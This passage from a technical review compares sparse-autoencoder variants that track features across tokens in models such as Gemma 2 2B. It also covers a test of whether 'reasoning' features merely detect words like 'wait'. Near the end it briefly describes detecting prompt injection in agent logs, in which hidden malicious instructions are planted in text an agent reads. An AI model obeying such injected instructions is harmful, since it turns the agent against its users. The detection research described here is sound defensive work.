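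Lubana and colleagues call **p**ₜ "predictable", but computing it requires the current hidden state, which the attention layer uses to decide which earlier ones to combine. So **p**ₜ isn't a forecast like the ones in studies of planning.

In Gemma 2 2B, the analyzer rebuilt hidden states about as well as the best ordinary dictionaries, explaining 73% to 79% of the variance on stories, web text and code. The predictable part made up about three quarters or more of the rebuilt vector's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance on its own, while the new part explained about 65%. This difference makes sense if the predictable part mostly captures a large component that changes little from one position to the next.

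The best evidence that the predictable part follows meaningful units comes from 50 short stories with clear breaks between events. The predictable part's values were much more similar for two tokens in the same event than for two in different events, while ordinary features showed little similarity in either case. Neighbouring positions should have somewhat similar values because they can draw on nearly the same earlier hidden states, but that alone wouldn't make the similarity drop where one event ends and another begins.

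A test on misleading sentences is harder to interpret. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers first take "the old man" as a noun phrase. The predictable parts of different phrases were about as similar to each other as in clear sentences such as "The sailors man the boat", while the similarities between ordinary features changed considerably. Lubana and colleagues take this as a sign that the predictable part reflects the correct reading. But a representation that barely responded to the difference between "old" and "sailors" would give the same result.

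They also ran a small causal test in which they placed words on a network of nine points and gave the model a long random walk through it. The model then predicted words connected to the current one. Replacing the predictable part at the last position with that of another point changed the predictions as expected for four of the nine points. The same edit with the other kinds of features never worked.

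The main drawback is that the predictable part is dense, so a person can't read it as a short list of features. Training was also sometimes unstable on Llama, though switching to BatchTopK solved this. The method worked less well in a deep layer.

### Keeping neighbouring positions similar

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep an ordinary encoder but train some features to stay stable from token to token. These "high-level" features make up 20% of the dictionary, and the other 80% are free to change. They train the high-level features to rebuild the hidden state as well as they can alone, and all the features to rebuild it together.

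They add a contrastive term, which compares positions from different texts. Let **z**ₜ(i) be the high-level features at position *t* of text *i*, and let *s* be the cosine similarity. For text *i*, one half of the term is:

−log [exp(s(**z**ₜ(i), **z**ₜ₋₁(i))) / sum over j of exp(s(**z**ₜ(i), **z**ₜ₋₁(j)))]

The other half swaps the roles of the two positions. The loss is low when neighbouring tokens have similar high-level features and tokens from other texts have different ones. Without the comparison between texts, the loss could be low even if the features never changed.

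In Gemma 2 2B, the new dictionary explained 75% of the variance, almost as much as BatchTopK's 76%. Its high-level features made smaller jumps between tokens, but its low-level features made larger ones, and the dictionary as a whole was no smoother than BatchTopK. The added term therefore seems to sort features into stable and changeable groups without making the whole dictionary more stable. Even this sorting may depend on the training run. When Luo and colleagues trained the same kind of dictionary on a small Pythia model, the high-level group was less smooth than the low-level one, the opposite of what Bhalla and colleagues had found.

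Probes on the new dictionary were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and they lost little accuracy on parts of speech. The contrastive term trains the features to distinguish texts, so the improvement in telling questions apart is unsurprising. The improvement on subjects is more informative because training did not use subject labels.

The choice of neighbour also affects which features the dictionary learns. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one up to about 25 tokens back, accuracy on the source question rose by 0.11 and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. Anyone using the method therefore has to decide how long the relevant units are.

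Bhalla and colleagues also joined four unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article on *Animal Farm*. The most active features mostly changed where one text ended and the next began, but some stayed active into the next text. The encoder reads only one hidden state at a time, so the model's hidden states there must still have contained something that activated those features.

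In steering experiments with 30 concepts, the high-level features changed the topic of the output and kept it more coherent than features from ordinary dictionaries did. At high strengths, the ordinary features often made the model repeat tokens. This is causal evidence that the directions affect what the model writes, but it doesn't show that the model uses each one as a unit. The method needs more memory during training because every example has to include a neighbour.

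### A timescale for each feature

Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each feature should last. Their persistent sparse autoencoder first computes sparse activities **a**ₜ in the ordinary way. Each feature *j* then has a running value, or state, which combines its previous state with its current activity:

sₜ = λⱼ sₜ₋₁ + (1 − λⱼ) aₜ

The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from these running values. Training sets each λⱼ between 0 and 0.999, and pushes it higher if keeping the feature's past activity helps to rebuild later hidden states. If a feature receives no new activity, its state is multiplied by λⱼ at every token. With λⱼ = 0.9, the state halves in about seven tokens.

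Most features had low values of λⱼ and responded mainly to the current token, such as the word "In" at the start of a sentence. The slowest 1% tended to follow broad topics. For example, a cosmology feature in Gemma 2 2B had a λⱼ of 0.918. Even this feature's state would decay quickly, falling by half in about eight tokens and to 1.4% of its initial value after 50.

Luo and colleagues also compared the three new methods with an ordinary dictionary, giving each the same number of features and training tokens. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B. The explanation score measures how well a language model can describe a feature and then use the description to predict where it will be active:

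| Dictionary | Variance explained | Explanation score | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BatchTopK | 73% | 0.87 | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analyzer | 62% | 0.78 (new part only) | 1,112 million |
| Temporal sparse autoencoder | 70% | 0.85 | 76 million |
| Persistent sparse autoencoder | 73% | 0.85 | 76 million |

The analyzer's low score conflicts with Lubana and colleagues' own results. They trained it on about twice as many tokens, which may matter for a method with so many more parameters.

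The persistent version matches BatchTopK here, but its decoder reads about 560 nonzero values at each position, compared with about 20 for BatchTopK. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest values, the persistent version explained 69% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. The persistent version's slow features were harder to describe than its fast ones, with scores of 0.79 and 0.89. Because each λⱼ is fixed after training, a feature can't keep its state throughout a long passage and then drop it as soon as the topic changes.

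### Following the wording or the reasoning

A feature with a broad label such as "cosmology" can respond to something much narrower. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for features that supposedly represent reasoning, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Researchers often find such features by comparing activity on written-out reasoning with activity on other text. But written reasoning contains many words like "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detected only those words would pass the comparison.

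For each configuration of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. They found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into text without reasoning. In different versions of the test, they inserted three single tokens, two pairs or one sequence of three, or added the words that usually came before the tokens. They measured the change in activity as:

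d = (average activity after insertion − average activity before) / pooled standard deviation

A feature counted as token-driven if *d* was at least 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Lower thresholds were used for weaker effects. Across 22 configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates became active after the insertion.

For each of the remaining features, a language model wrote text that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and paraphrased passages of reasoning to try to keep it inactive. Ma and colleagues found no feature that reliably tracked reasoning through all these changes. In a small steering study, changing the features also had little effect on benchmark results.

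They suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours simple cues. Suppose a hidden state contains the cue "wait" with strength 1, plus a reasoning process spread evenly over 100 directions with strength 0.1 in each. The two parts have the same length. If the dictionary has an orthogonal direction for each, the best sparse code subtracts β/2 from every value and replaces any negative result with zero. With β = 0.4, the cue's strength falls to 0.8, but all 100 values for the reasoning process become zero.

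Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplified model. Their test is also strict, because they classify each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion, and a single active position is enough to raise a feature's score for a whole text. Inserting "wait" might also lead the model to represent the start of a reasoning step. The results are still good evidence against labelling a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but they don't rule out a representation of reasoning spread over many features.

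### Are smoother features better units?

The added objectives guarantee some of the new dictionaries' smoothness. In the persistent autoencoder, the running average limits how fast a slow feature's state can change, so Luo and colleagues also measured the activity that goes into the average. In Gemma 2 2B, this activity jumped more between tokens for slow features than for ordinary ones, so the slow features' smoothness comes from the averaging.

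The same seems true of much of their information about topics. Luo and colleagues joined sentences on four topics and compared the slow features at different positions. Average similarity was 0.57 higher within a topic than between topics when they used the states, but only 0.03 higher when they used the activity.

They also applied a running average to an ordinary dictionary after training and used linear probes to identify the current subject. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

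| Dictionary for Gemma 2 2B | Probe with 1% of features | Probe with all features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BatchTopK | 0.52 | 0.79 | 73% |
| The same with a fixed λ of 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Persistent sparse autoencoder | 0.80 | 0.83 | 73% |

The 1% is a random selection of features in the first two rows and the slowest features in the last. With all features available, averaging the ordinary ones gave the best result. One token may contain little evidence about the topic, so averaging over several can help. A smooth feature can therefore predict the topic well even if no single hidden state represents it in that form.

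The persistent version has the advantage of concentrating this information in a few features while still rebuilding the hidden state accurately. The learned timescales also reflect something in the model, since its own hidden states stayed elevated for longer along the directions of features with a higher λⱼ. This measurement doesn't use the running average.

To separate the two sources of smoothness, one could join passages of different lengths and measure when the feature for the old topic fades. If fading always takes the number of tokens that λⱼ predicts, the averaging determines the timing. If the feature fades at the boundary regardless of passage length, the change in text determines it. One could also set the state to zero in the middle of a passage. If the feature soon becomes active again without a new mention of the topic, the current hidden states must still contain the information.

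The insertion test would also work here, for example by putting "Banach space", a term from mathematics, into a recipe. A slow mathematics feature might stay active for several tokens afterwards, even though the recipe is still not about mathematics. A feature for a name such as "Space Needle" should become active once the model has identified the name and stop when the name ends. The three studies of new dictionaries tested mainly topics and events, which last much longer than a name.

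Testing whether the model uses the unit requires changing the model's hidden states. Luo and colleagues did this in a study of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They had Gemma 2 2B read records of an agent's work and say whether an injection had occurred. Adding a direction built from slow features made the model more likely to say yes, and had a larger effect than adding directions built from other features. But they added it only at the end of the question, so the result shows that the direction can affect the answer, not that the model had kept the information in that direction since reading the injection.

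A more selective test would remove a feature's direction at every position in one unit, then ask the model about that unit and its neighbour. Only the answer about the first unit should change. Running the same test on ordinary features that explain as much of the hidden state would provide a comparison.

Smoothness across positions could make some units harder to detect. Speech models and Qwen3-32B seem to move information into different directions when a new sound or character begins, so a feature that persists along one direction could miss the change. Training the "-ight" feature in Gemma 2 9B to be similar at neighbouring positions could make it harder to distinguish line breaks where a rhyme is due from those where none is.
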